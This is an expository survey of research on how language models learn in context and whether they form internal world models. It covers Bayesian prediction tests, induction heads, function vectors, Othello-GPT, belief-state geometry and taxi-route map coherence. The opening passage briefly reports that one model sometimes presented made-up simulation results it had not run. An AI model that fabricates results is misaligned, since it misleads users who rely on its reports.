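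A harder version of ProteinWorld had no exact formula for the posterior. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but could not run one, and it sometimes reported made-up results. When the researchers let it run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal agent.

The failures of models that answered without reasoning first are evidence that these models don't update stated probabilities accurately, but only weak evidence that they can't infer structure from context. ProteinWorld requires a model to multiply and normalise many numbers before it answers, and a model could fail at this and still work out an unstated rule from examples. Similarly, the successes show that models can apply Bayes' rule when a prompt supplies the probabilities, but not that they do the same calculation when they read ordinary demonstrations.

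Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, used much simpler arithmetic. Their models saw a few numbers drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 60 and had to predict the next one. Some prompts also described the unknown mean, for example as drawn from a normal distribution with mean 510 and standard deviation 30. With a description centred on $m$ and $n$ demonstrations that average $\bar y$, the ideal prediction is

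$$\frac{c\,m+n\,\bar y}{c+n}$$

where $c$ is the number of demonstrations that the description is worth in precision. A standard deviation of 30 gives $c=(60/30)^2=4$. If two demonstrations average 570, the ideal prediction is then 530. With a standard deviation of 10, $c$ is 36 and the prediction is 513.

They measured how many extra demonstrations each model needed to do as well without the description. For the ideal predictor, the more precise description was worth 34.6 demonstrations. For each of the five models tested without reasoning, it was worth less than a third as many. With reasoning, four of six models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, had almost the same error as the ideal predictor. The two runs of Opus 4.6 differed only in the reasoning setting, so its improvement must come from reasoning.

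A precise description is also more accurate, so a model could benefit from it without using the stated precision. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by keeping the precise descriptions but giving their standard deviation as 30 instead of 10. The value of the descriptions fell to 13.7 demonstrations for the ideal predictor and to between 11 and 14 for Opus 4.6, GPT-6 Sol and Gemma 4 31B with reasoning. These models were therefore using the stated precision, much as exact updating requires.

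In a final test, the prompt stated a 10% chance that the description was wrong and the mean could be anything from 100 to 999. The model had to infer from the demonstrations whether the description was right. For example, if the description gives the mean as 510, give or take 10, and the first demonstration is 800, the probability that the description is right should fall from 90% to less than 0.1%. The description was worth 5.0 demonstrations to the ideal predictor, but only 0.3 to a predictor that kept this probability at 90%. With reasoning, GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6 matched the ideal predictor, and Claude Haiku 5.5 got about two thirds of the way there. Without reasoning, the description was worth only about 1 demonstration to GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6, so they made little use of the evidence that a description was wrong.

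## Looking inside models: the components that carry out in-context learning

A model that predicts coin tosses well might keep a running count of heads and tails, or it might find an earlier stretch of tosses that resembles the latest one and copy what came next. Researchers examine the model's activations to find out which procedure it uses.

In a transformer, attention heads move information between tokens. A head gives each earlier token a weight, then adds information from the most heavily weighted ones to the current token's activations. Other components, called multilayer perceptrons, process each token's activations separately. GPT-J has 448 heads, 16 in each of its 28 layers.

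A probe shows only what information the activations contain. To test whether the model uses it, researchers can remove a head's contribution (ablation), replace activations with those from another prompt (patching) or steer the model, and see whether the output changes.

Such experiments can help show whether a model copies from demonstrations, uses them to retrieve a task it learned in pretraining, or constructs a procedure for a task that is new to it.

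### Induction heads

In the sequence A B … A, where A and B can be any tokens, an induction head makes B the likelier next token. It depends on a second head in an earlier layer:

1. The earlier head marks each token with its predecessor, so the activations at B record that A came before it.
2. When the model reaches the second A, the induction head gives most weight to the token marked with A as its predecessor. That token is B, and the head raises its probability.

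A single layer is not enough, because a head in the first layer can compare only the tokens themselves and has no record of what preceded B.

The procedure works for any pair of tokens, so it is not a stored table of which words tend to follow which. But it can only copy tokens that are already in the prompt. In the Curie prompt, "was" comes before "German" and "Indian", so an induction head that matched "was" would favour one of those. It could not produce "Polish", which does not appear there.

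Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, argued that such heads might nevertheless account for most in-context learning. They measured in-context learning broadly, as how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Like Riechers and colleagues' definition, this includes any benefit from a longer context.

They followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion weights. In every model with more than one layer, the measure rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then stayed level. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. Induction heads formed in the same period, which they call a phase change. One-layer models developed neither the heads nor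 the improvement.

They also altered the architecture to test whether the heads caused the improvement. The change let a head match directly against a token's predecessor, which makes induction possible with one layer. One-layer models then improved too, and deeper models improved earlier.

Ablation gave the most direct evidence. In small models made only of attention layers, removing induction heads eliminated almost all the benefit of a longer context. For small models that also had multilayer perceptrons, Olsson and colleagues consider the evidence that induction heads are the main mechanism only suggestive. They did not ablate their large models, so the evidence there is correlational. They add that larger models may form other multi-head circuits during the same phase change.

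Even in very small models, the A B … A rule does not fully describe what induction heads do. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that his team had tested two-layer models by replacing each head's attention weights with those of an idealised version. The ideal version of the earlier head preserved 99% of the original's benefit, but a simple version of the induction head preserved only about 65%. Letting the simple induction head match two preceding tokens as well as one added another 10 percentage points.

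Some induction heads in the largest model also did more than copy text literally. One matched words across English, French and German. Another responded to lines such as "January bird", each followed by a number for its category. It attended mainly to "April fish", which has the same pattern of month and animal, rather than to "grey bird", which shares a word. About 65% of its attention went to lines of the right category, compared with roughly 25% if it had treated the four categories alike. This is closer to reasoning by analogy than to repeating a string, but a few selected heads are not enough to establish how much of a large model's in-context learning works this way.

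### Function vectors

To answer "Polish", a model has to combine what the demonstrations show about the task with what it knows about Curie. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the part of the activations that represents the task.

They first gave GPT-J many prompts with demonstrations of antonyms and averaged its activations at the last token. When they added this average at layer 12 to prompts with no demonstrations, the model gave the correct antonym 24.3% of the time. They then isolated a more effective signal:

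1. For each head, they averaged its output over many prompts for the same task.
2. They gave the model prompts with shuffled labels, which no longer showed how inputs and outputs were related.
3. They replaced one head's output with its average from the first step and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.
4. They selected the heads with the largest average effect across tasks and added up those heads' average outputs for the task in question.

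If the correct answer has a probability of 0.10 with shuffled labels and 0.15 after the replacement, the head's effect is 0.05. The sum in the last step is the function vector for task $t$,

$$v_t=\sum_{a\in\mathcal A}\bar a^{\,t}$$

where $\mathcal A$ is the set of selected heads and $\bar a^{\,t}$ is the average output of head $a$ on that task. For GPT-J, ten of the 448 heads were enough.

The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and translation into French, with the vector added about a third of the way through the model. The average includes only queries that the model answered correctly with ten demonstrations, so 100% would mean that the vector fully replaced the demonstrations.

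| Model | No demonstrations | With function vector | Shuffled labels | With function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion weights | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX, 20 billion | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The vector worked better with shuffled demonstrations than with none, probably because shuffled demonstrations still show the format and the kind of answer required, as in Min and colleagues' tests with random labels.

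The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J gave an antonym of x 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% with it. With the French vector, it completed "The word 'daily' means" with "tous les jours".

Todd and colleagues tested whether a function vector only makes certain answers more likely, such as the names of capital cities. They built substitute vectors that favoured the same 100 output words to the same degree. With these substitutes, accuracy without demonstrations fell from 83.2% to 58.1% for capitals and from 48.2% to 4.8% for antonyms. A list of likely answers explains much of the effect for capitals but very little for antonyms. Adding a function vector in the late layers had little effect, which suggests that the vector starts a computation that later layers carry out.

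They then tested whether function vectors combine. Given a list of countries, one task is to copy the first, another is to copy the last, and a third is to name the capital of the first. A vector for naming the capital of the last should be

$$v_{\text{last capital}}=v_{\text{first capital}}+v_{\text{last copy}}-v_{\text{first copy}}$$

The table shows GPT-J's accuracy on eight such tasks when the model is given ten demonstrations, a function vector extracted from that task, or a vector built from the other three.

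| Task, applied to the last item | Ten demonstrations | Extracted vector | Combined vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalise its first letter | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| Capitalise the word | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Country to capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Product to company | 35% | 30% | 41% |
| Present to past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Singular to plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| English to French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

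The combined vector did better than ten demonstrations on three tasks and much worse on the other five. Todd and colleagues suggest that choosing an item and transforming it may involve separate mechanisms, which would explain why vectors for the two can sometimes be added. Because the researchers added the vectors themselves, the result shows that some task representations can be combined, but not that the model combines them when it reads a prompt.

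Function vectors are good evidence that models retrieve known tasks. The vector for capitals specifies the task, and the model retrieves the capitals from its weights. But all these tasks draw on knowledge from pretraining, so the experiments do not test whether demonstrations of an unfamiliar rule would produce a working vector.

Later studies find similar representations with other methods. In 2023, Hendel and colleagues extracted "task vectors" from a token's full activations instead of from selected heads, according to *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026). *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) selects heads without patching, by measuring how much each head's output on a task's prompts differs from its average output on general text.

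How well this method works depends on the token and the model. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025), effective function vectors tended to appear only at the colon just before an answer, and inserting one did not get Gemma 3 models to do a task without demonstrations. Models may still represent the task where the method fails, but in a form it cannot transfer.

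*Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) finds that Gemma-2 2B identifies the task in two stages. Its lower layers represent each demonstration in light of earlier ones, and its higher layers combine these representations. The first stage mattered more for some tasks than for others, and it may be especially useful when individual demonstrations are ambiguous. A model that only matched the query to the most similar demonstration would not need the second stage.

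### Which heads matter for few-shot tasks

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with the heads that produce function vectors. They studied 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They gave each head one score for attending to the right token in repeated random sequences and another for its effect in Todd and colleagues' procedure.

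The 2% of heads with the highest induction scores and the 2% with the highest function-vector scores did not overlap in seven of the models, and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the others. The two scores were still related, since in most models the top function-vector heads had higher induction scores than about 90 to 95% of all heads.

This relation can make an ablation misleading, because removing induction heads also removes some heads that contribute to function vectors. In Yin and Steinhardt's first test, removing induction heads lowered accuracy on tasks with ten demonstrations more than removing random heads did. They then repeated the test but kept the top function-vector heads. In this second test, removing induction heads from models with more than 1 billion weights lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction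 heads still lowered accuracy substantially, and the difference grew with model size. In the smallest model, removing either kind of head had a similar effect.

Yin and Steinhardt's results mostly reversed when they used the measure from Olsson and colleagues. In models with more than 345 million weights, removing induction heads reduced the benefit of a longer context more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference was smaller in larger models. The two papers therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Copying helps a model predict text that repeats itself, but it doesn't help the model translate a new word after ten demonstrations.

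The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them for their effect on prompts with demonstrations, but selected induction heads for their attention to random tokens. They reduced this problem by selecting the heads on some tasks and testing them on others. Their result is good evidence that the larger models do not rely mainly on literal copying for few-shot tasks. It is weaker evidence against approximate matching of examples, because Todd and colleagues found that function-vector heads attend mainly to the answers in the demonstrations, which looks much like the attention pattern of an induction head.

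Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads. In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up with high function-vector scores had high induction scores earlier in training, but no head changed in the opposite direction. Researchers could test this hypothesis by removing induction heads during training and checking whether function-vector heads still develop.

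### Activations in the shape of a graph

Capitals and antonyms are familiar tasks, but researchers can also invent a structure that no training text contains. *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025), by Park and colleagues, places unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" at random on a grid or another graph. The prompt lists the words visited by a random walk, which moves at each step from one word to a neighbouring one. The prompt doesn't include the graph, but to continue the list correctly, the model has to name a neighbour of the last word.

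The researchers averaged Llama-3.1-8B's activations for each word and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. As the prompt grew longer, the plot came to look like the grid. One measure of the change is the Dirichlet energy,

$$E=\sum_{(i,j)}\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2$$

where the sum covers all pairs of neighbouring words and $h_i$ is the average activation for word $i$. A low value means that neighbours have similar activations. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise rapidly. Park and colleagues concluded that the model reorganises its representations to match the graph, and that this allows it to do the task.

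The words' usual meanings don't prevent this. *Structured In-Context Task Representations*, which also uses grids and rings, reports that the new structure can appear in different dimensions from the usual meanings.

However, the model can do the task without representing the graph. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, a 2026 reply, points out that consecutive words in a random walk are always neighbours. If "sand" once followed "apple", "sand" is always a valid prediction when "apple" appears again. An induction head makes this kind of prediction, and ablating the heads in induction circuits substantially reduced performance.

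The same circuits could also produce the shape, since their first head adds information about the preceding word to each word's activations. Suppose the words form a large ring, each word starts with a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the others, and this head adds half of the preceding word's vector. After averaging over many visits, each word's activations contain a quarter of each neighbour's vector. The dot product of two words' averages, which measures their similarity, is 0.5 for neighbours, 0.06 for words two steps apart and 0 for words further apart. The averages would therefore reflect the ring even though the head adds information only about the preceding word.

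A model that had built a usable map should be able to use it for other purposes. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) finds that models' activations come to match such graphs, including a five-by-five grid of words, but that the models often cannot use these representations flexibly. The graph experiments therefore show that new structure can form in the activations, but they are weak evidence that the model uses it to solve the task, and copying explains the performance more simply.

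### A subspace that carries concepts

*Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger causal claim. The main task is a reverse dictionary, in which a model reads a description such as "Earth's natural satellite" and must name the object. Llama-3.1 70B was right 74.6% of the time with one demonstration and 88.0% with 24.

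Xu and colleagues looked at the activations at the last token of prompts about many different objects. From the middle layers onwards, the activations for these objects differed from one another in a way that was consistent across layers. The researchers identified the directions of these differences, which together make up what they call a conceptual subspace. With more demonstrations, the arrangement of objects within this subspace depended less on which demonstrations the prompt contained.

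To test whether the subspace matters, they corrupted part of a prompt and then patched in only the subspace component of the activations from the intact prompt. They measured the result as

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\log p_{\text{patched}}-\log p_{\text{corrupted}}}{\log p_{\text{intact}}-\log p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where each $p$ is the probability of the right word. With 24 demonstrations, recovery peaked at 90.9% after corruption of the descriptions in the demonstrations, 87.8% after corruption of their labels, and 98.2% after corruption of the query. The peaks came at around layers 40 to 42 of 80. Random subspaces with the same number of dimensions recovered much less. The logarithms make recovery look more complete than it would on a scale of probabilities. For example, if the right word has a probability of 0.8 with the intact prompt, 0.01 with the corrupted one and 0.5 after patching,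 the recovery is 89%.

Removing the subspace reduced the log probability of the right word by more than 1 in the most sensitive layers, so its probability fell to less than 37% of its original value. Keeping only the subspace preserved nearly all the original performance in most layers. The model did not fail completely without the subspace, which suggests it has other ways to reach the answer. The effects were weaker in smaller models.

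In a further test, they took the difference between the activations for two objects under one set of demonstrations, rotated it to fit the subspace for a second set, and added it to the activations under that second set. This strongly shifted the model's answer from one object to the other, almost as much as a difference taken from the second set itself.

These interventions show that the model uses information in the subspace to answer, but they provide less evidence about how it infers the task. Xu and colleagues found the subspace by looking for directions that distinguish objects, so it probably represents which object the answer should name. The intact and corrupted prompts had the same query, and by layer 40 of the intact run, the model may already have worked out the answer. If so, patching would restore "moon" without restoring the inference that led to it.

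Their study of attention heads is more relevant to that inference. The heads that mattered most when the demonstrations were corrupted were mainly in layers 17 to 40. They attended mostly to the demonstrations before about layer 38, and attention shifted to the query beyond about layer 40. This order resembles the two stages in Gemma-2 2B. But the main task requires a model to name everyday objects that it knows from pretraining, so the results are more consistent with the model using the demonstrations to retrieve what it already knows than with it constructing a new task.

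### Hidden context switches

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) uses a rule that a model can learn only from the prompt. Each of four nonsense words, such as "baf" and "teq", has a correct response, either "left" or "right". After 15 to 32 trials, the correct response to every word reverses without warning. The prompt records each word with its correct response and a reward.

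Suppose "baf" required "left" and "teq" required "right", and the model has just learned that "baf" now requires "right". A learner that treats each word separately will still answer "right" for "teq", but one that infers that the hidden context has changed will answer "left", although it has seen no example of "teq" since the switch.

Zeng and Wang ran 30 sessions with each of 11 open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. They excluded sessions in which the model had not learned the responses at all, then classed a remaining session as showing inference if the model's accuracy on the first new word after the initial trial of each context was significantly above chance. With 12 switches, this requires at least ten correct answers, which a model would reach by guessing in 2% of sessions.

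The open models met this criterion in 16.2% of sessions, and larger models met it more often. Average accuracy on these trials was only 45%, so the models tended slightly towards the old response. People showed inference more often, but the comparison is not entirely fair because Zeng and Wang excluded people whose overall accuracy was below 80%. Someone who relearned all four words perfectly after every switch would make about four errors in an average block of 23.5 trials and score 83%, so a few more mistakes would exclude them. Someone who inferred the switch could make several more mistakes and still pass.

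They tested whether the models represented the hidden context in the same way for every word. They trained a classifier to distinguish the two contexts using activations for some of the words, then tested it on the others. Its accuracy was 85.0% in sessions with inference and 75.4% in sessions without, and the difference was clearest in the higher layers. The word itself could be decoded from the activations with about 99% accuracy in both kinds of session. This evidence comes only from reading activations. Part of the difference may also be due to model size, since larger models showed inference more often and tended to represent the context more clearly.

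Two further experiments changed the models' weights. Fine-tuning on other sequences from the same task raised the share of sessions with inference from 16.2% to 76.1% and made the representation of the context more consistent. The other experiment rewarded activations in which a change of context, response or outcome had a similar effect whatever the values of the other two. This raised the share to 43.2%, even though the model was not trained to predict any responses.

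This second kind of training increased accuracy on the first new word by 21 percentage points when the researchers applied it to the higher layers, 17 for the middle layers and 5 for the lower layers, where the gain was not statistically significant. This is good evidence that the organisation of the activations affects inference. But the training used the identity of the hidden context, which the model would normally have to work out, so the result does not show that pretraining gives models the ability to infer it.

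Copying from earlier blocks could also explain the behaviour, and more simply. Each session had 10 to 16 blocks and alternated between the same two contexts, so from the third block onwards the prompt already contained an earlier block with the same rule. An attention head that matched more than one token could find an earlier block in which "baf" went with "right", and copy the response to "teq" from there. Only the first switch in a session requires the model to apply a reversal it has not yet seen, but Zeng and Wang's classification pools all the switches.

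The mapping from "baf" to "left" is new to the model, so the model cannot have retrieved it from pretraining and must take it from the prompt. It could do so by copying from earlier blocks or by representing the rule and its reversal. None of these studies clearly shows a model constructing a new task. A stricter test would use demonstrations of an invented rule, such as the "Baz" and "Rud" classes that Confavreux and colleagues defined by a line on a grid. A function vector extracted from those prompts would then be added while the model classified new points without demonstrations. If the model classified them correctly, the vector would have to carry the rule, because the model would have no examples to copy and no such task to retrieve from pretraining.

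## Looking inside models: representations of the world behind the text

A list of the moves in a board game does not show the board. A program could predict the next move from which moves usually follow one another, but a few moves into most games it would reach a sequence that was not in its training data. It would predict better if it tracked the position, because the position determines which moves are legal. The same reasoning applies to other text that depends on something it doesn't show, as directions through a city depend on the street layout. If tracking this hidden structure is the easiest way to predict the text, training on prediction should give a model internal representations of the structure.

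*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) quotes a strong version of this argument from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in 2023 that predicting the next token well means that "you understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". The argument depends on a premise that can fail, because a shortcut may be easier to learn than the source and almost as accurate on the training data.

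Most of these experiments keep the task the same in every prompt, unlike the work on function vectors and induction heads. But the position differs from game to game, so a model that represents it must have computed it from the context.

### A definition of "world model"

Researchers use the term "world model" in several senses. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a definition that builds on probes. Let $w$ be the state of the world that produced the input $x$, and let $f_1(x)$ be the activations that the network computes from that input. The network contains a world model if

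$$g\big(f_1(x)\big)=\varphi(w)$$

where $\varphi(w)$ is a simplified description of the world and $g$ is a simple function, such as a linear probe. In a board game, $x$ is the list of moves and $\varphi(w)$ is the position. The function $g$ has to be simple because a complicated one could work out the position from the moves by itself, even if the network had not.

Three further conditions exclude trivial cases.

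| Condition | Requirement | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | No equally simple function gets the description directly from the input | A network that only passes on what the input already shows |
| Emergent | No equally simple function gets the description from the output | A network whose task was to report the description |
| Causal | The description determines some aspect of the output | Information that is present but unused |

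The definition covers only the current state of the world, so a network can satisfy it without being able to simulate what would happen next. The definition also concerns how a network works, not how accurate it is. A table that listed the next position for every possible sequence of moves in noughts and crosses would be perfectly accurate, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg see little point in saying that it models the game.

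### Othello

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) tested the argument with Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. Trapped discs change colour, so a disc can change colour many times in a game.

Othello-GPT is an eight-layer transformer trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with one token for each of the 60 playable squares. It received no rules and no information about how the squares fit together. One version was trained on about 112,000 championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. In new games, the move the network rated most probable was illegal 5.17% of the time for the championship version and 0.01% for the random-game version, compared with 93.29%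 for an untrained network.

To rule out recall, they trained another version without the games that open on C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of possible games, but the error rate was still only 0.02%. The network had never seen the test sequences, although it may have seen some of the same positions, since different sequences of moves can lead to the same board.

The researchers then trained probes to identify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, not much better than the 27% for an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer had a lowest error of 1.7% for the random-game version and 9.4% for the championship version, compared with about 25% for an untrained network.

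To test whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues changed its activations until the probe classified one square as a different colour. If the altered board had $N$ legal moves, they took the network's $N$ highest-rated moves and counted as errors any illegal moves among them and any legal moves that were missing. The average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the network's original predictions. On altered boards that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

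The result on unreachable boards is the stronger one. These boards cannot occur in the training data, so the network could not have memorized the right moves for them. It must apply something like the rules of Othello to whatever board its activations represent.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict the wrong categories. The random-game version represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. "Mine" means black on one move and white on the next, and a linear probe for colour cannot account for that change. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75.0% for linear probes for colour.

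These probes also made editing much simpler, because activation steering was enough to change a disc's owner or erase the disc. The network made an average of 0.10 errors after a change of owner and 0.02 after an erasure, compared with about 2.7 for its original predictions.

Othello-GPT meets most of the conditions in the definition. However, a linear function of the move list can determine which squares are occupied, so the network did not have to learn that part of the board. The owner of each disc is more informative because it depends on the captures.

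Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello games. They report that all seven learned the layout of the board, with up to 99% accuracy in an unsupervised test, and that the models learned very similar features. The finding therefore does not depend on one small network. But because the models were trained on Othello games, the result does not show how much of the world a model represents after training on ordinary text.

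### Beliefs about a hidden process

A list of Othello moves determines the board exactly, but most text leaves the state of its source uncertain. To predict such text as well as possible, a model must track the probability of each state the source could be in. Shai and colleagues worked out how a network should represent these probabilities, then tested whether one did.

One of their examples is a source that moves through three states in a fixed cycle. In the first state it outputs 0, in the second it outputs 1, and in the third it outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability. An observer who knows these rules but starts at an unknown point in the cycle gives each state a probability of 1/3. After each token $x$, the observer updates the list of probabilities $\eta$ by

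$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1}$$

Each entry of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ is the probability that the source outputs $x$ and moves from one given state to another. $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The update is Bayes' rule combined with one step of the cycle.

Suppose the first token is 0. The first state always outputs 0 and the third does so half the time, so the first state is twice as likely to have produced it. The source has since moved one step, so it is now in the second state with probability 2/3 and in the first with probability 1/3.

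| Tokens seen | First state | Second state | Third state | Probability that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Since the three probabilities add up to 1, each row corresponds to a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. The observer starts at the centre. The sequence 0, 1 leads to a corner, and 1, 0 leads to the middle of a side.

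Those two sequences lead to the same forecast for the next token, but a good predictor must still distinguish them. If the next token is 0 in both cases, the one after it must be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. A network that kept only its forecast for the next token would lose information needed to predict the token after that.

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on two harder processes. One of them, Mess3, has three states and three tokens, and the observer's possible beliefs form a fractal inside the triangle, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. A linear map from the 64 activations in the final layer reproduced this pattern, even when fitted to 20% of the inputs and tested on the rest. When the researchers shuffled which beliefs went with which inputs, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal was not a product of the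 fitting method.

In Mess3, a network that represented only its next forecast would produce a similar pattern. The second process distinguishes such a network from one that represents beliefs. It outputs two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An ideal observer of this process has 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same forecast for the next token. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs closely ($R^2=0.95$, where 1 is a perfect fit) and distances between forecasts much less closely ($R^2=0.31$). No single layer contained the whole geometry, but the activations of all the layers together did.

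The probabilities in these experiments are posteriors, which connects them to the theory of Xie and colleagues. If the hidden state included the latent task, such a network would represent a posterior over tasks. However, Shai and colleagues trained each network on a single process, so there was no task to infer. The processes also had at most five states and three tokens. The researchers point out that for natural language, the full set of beliefs would have more dimensions than the activations, so a model could represent it only in compressed form.

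They also made no edits, and they acknowledge not knowing whether the networks contain a mechanism for Bayesian updating. Accurate prediction also does not require this geometry, because someone has built a transformer by hand that predicts the second process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

### Places and dates in language models

Evidence from ordinary language models is often weaker. Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2023 that linear probes could recover geographic and chronological information from a language model's activations. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg question whether this is a learned world model, because simple counts of which words occur near one another already contain a rough linear map of the world. "Lyon", for example, probably occurs near "Paris" more often than near "Osaka". The network might therefore have had to infer very little of the map that a probe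 recovers.

The location of a well-known city is a fact the model stored during training, whereas Othello-GPT has to work out a new board for every game. Even a convincing map of cities would therefore be weak evidence of whether a model infers structure from its prompt.

### Taxi routes and an incoherent map

A network may contain information about each state and still treat those states inconsistently. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested networks' predictions for such inconsistencies. If two partial routes have reached the same street corner and have the same destination, a model with a coherent map should accept the same further directions after both.

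Checking whether the next step is legal can miss serious failures. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that chooses columns at random and keeps no record of the game will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

They therefore used longer continuations. A model accepts a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above 1%. The compression score is the share of cases in which a model accepts the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. Distinction recall uses pairs of sequences that lead to different states. It is the share of continuations legal in only one of the two states that the model accepts after the sequence that allows them and not after the other.

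The main experiment used taxi journeys in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence listed an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions. One transformer learned from shortest routes, a second from shortest routes with random variations to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks. On new pairs of places, the first model found the true shortest route 97% of the time. Nearly every turn the three models predicted was legal. Linear probes identified the current intersection from the models' activations with 91%, 92% and 99% accuracy, respectively.

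The table also includes the two versions of Othello-GPT. The last three columns show how often a model completed a valid route or game when the researchers sometimes replaced its choice with a random legal one.

| Training data | Compression | Distinction recall | No replacements | 1% replaced | 10% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest routes with variations | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% |
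| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Championship Othello | 0.00 | 0.27 | 100% | 66% | 5% |
| Random Othello games | 0.98 | 1.00 | 100% | 99% | 97% |

The shortest-route model probably rarely recovered from even one detour. Its training sequences averaged about 40 tokens, so if detours affect 1% of turns, about two thirds of routes will have none, which is close to the model's 69% success rate.

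Vafa and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the street map implied by each model's routes. They used real streets wherever possible and added a false one only when a route required it. The maps contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed above other streets. As a control, the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors. This produced a map much closer to the real one, so occasional slips by a system with the right map do not fully explain the model's errors.

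The compression score is strict, because one disagreement in 30 sampled continuations counts as a failure for the whole pair. But Vafa and colleagues report that the number of samples made little difference, which suggests the low scores do not come from rare disagreements. The score also depends on the length of the continuations tested. The random-walk model scored 100% when the test covered only the next turn and 50% when it covered full continuations.

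The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games, in which the edits had succeeded, also passed the coherence tests, so the results do not show that prediction always produces an incoherent model. Random walks and random games include many situations that efficient drivers and expert players avoid. A model trained only on shortest routes gets no examples of drivers recovering after leaving the best route.

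An incoherent map may also matter little in practice. The random-walk model failed half of the compression tests, and its reconstructed map was incoherent too. But it completed 97% of its routes when the researchers replaced half of its turns at random.

### Later tests and large language models

Zhong, Liao and colleagues repeated the taxi experiment in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), using a new 12-layer transformer trained on shortest routes, and got almost the same results. The model completed 99.3% of ordinary routes and 69.2% of routes when detours affected 1% of turns. Its compression score was 0.108.

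They then tried to make the model's map more coherent by training it to predict several tokens at once, which helped but did not come close to solving the problem. In theory, this training should make the representations of different histories more similar when they lead to the same future. It can also lead a model to favour illegal shortcuts towards that future, so they added a penalty to keep its predictions close to the activations it would have on the real route. The best version raised the compression score to 0.143 and success with detours to 73.3%. However, its distinction precision, the share of its distinctions between states that were real, fell from 0.357 to 0.285.

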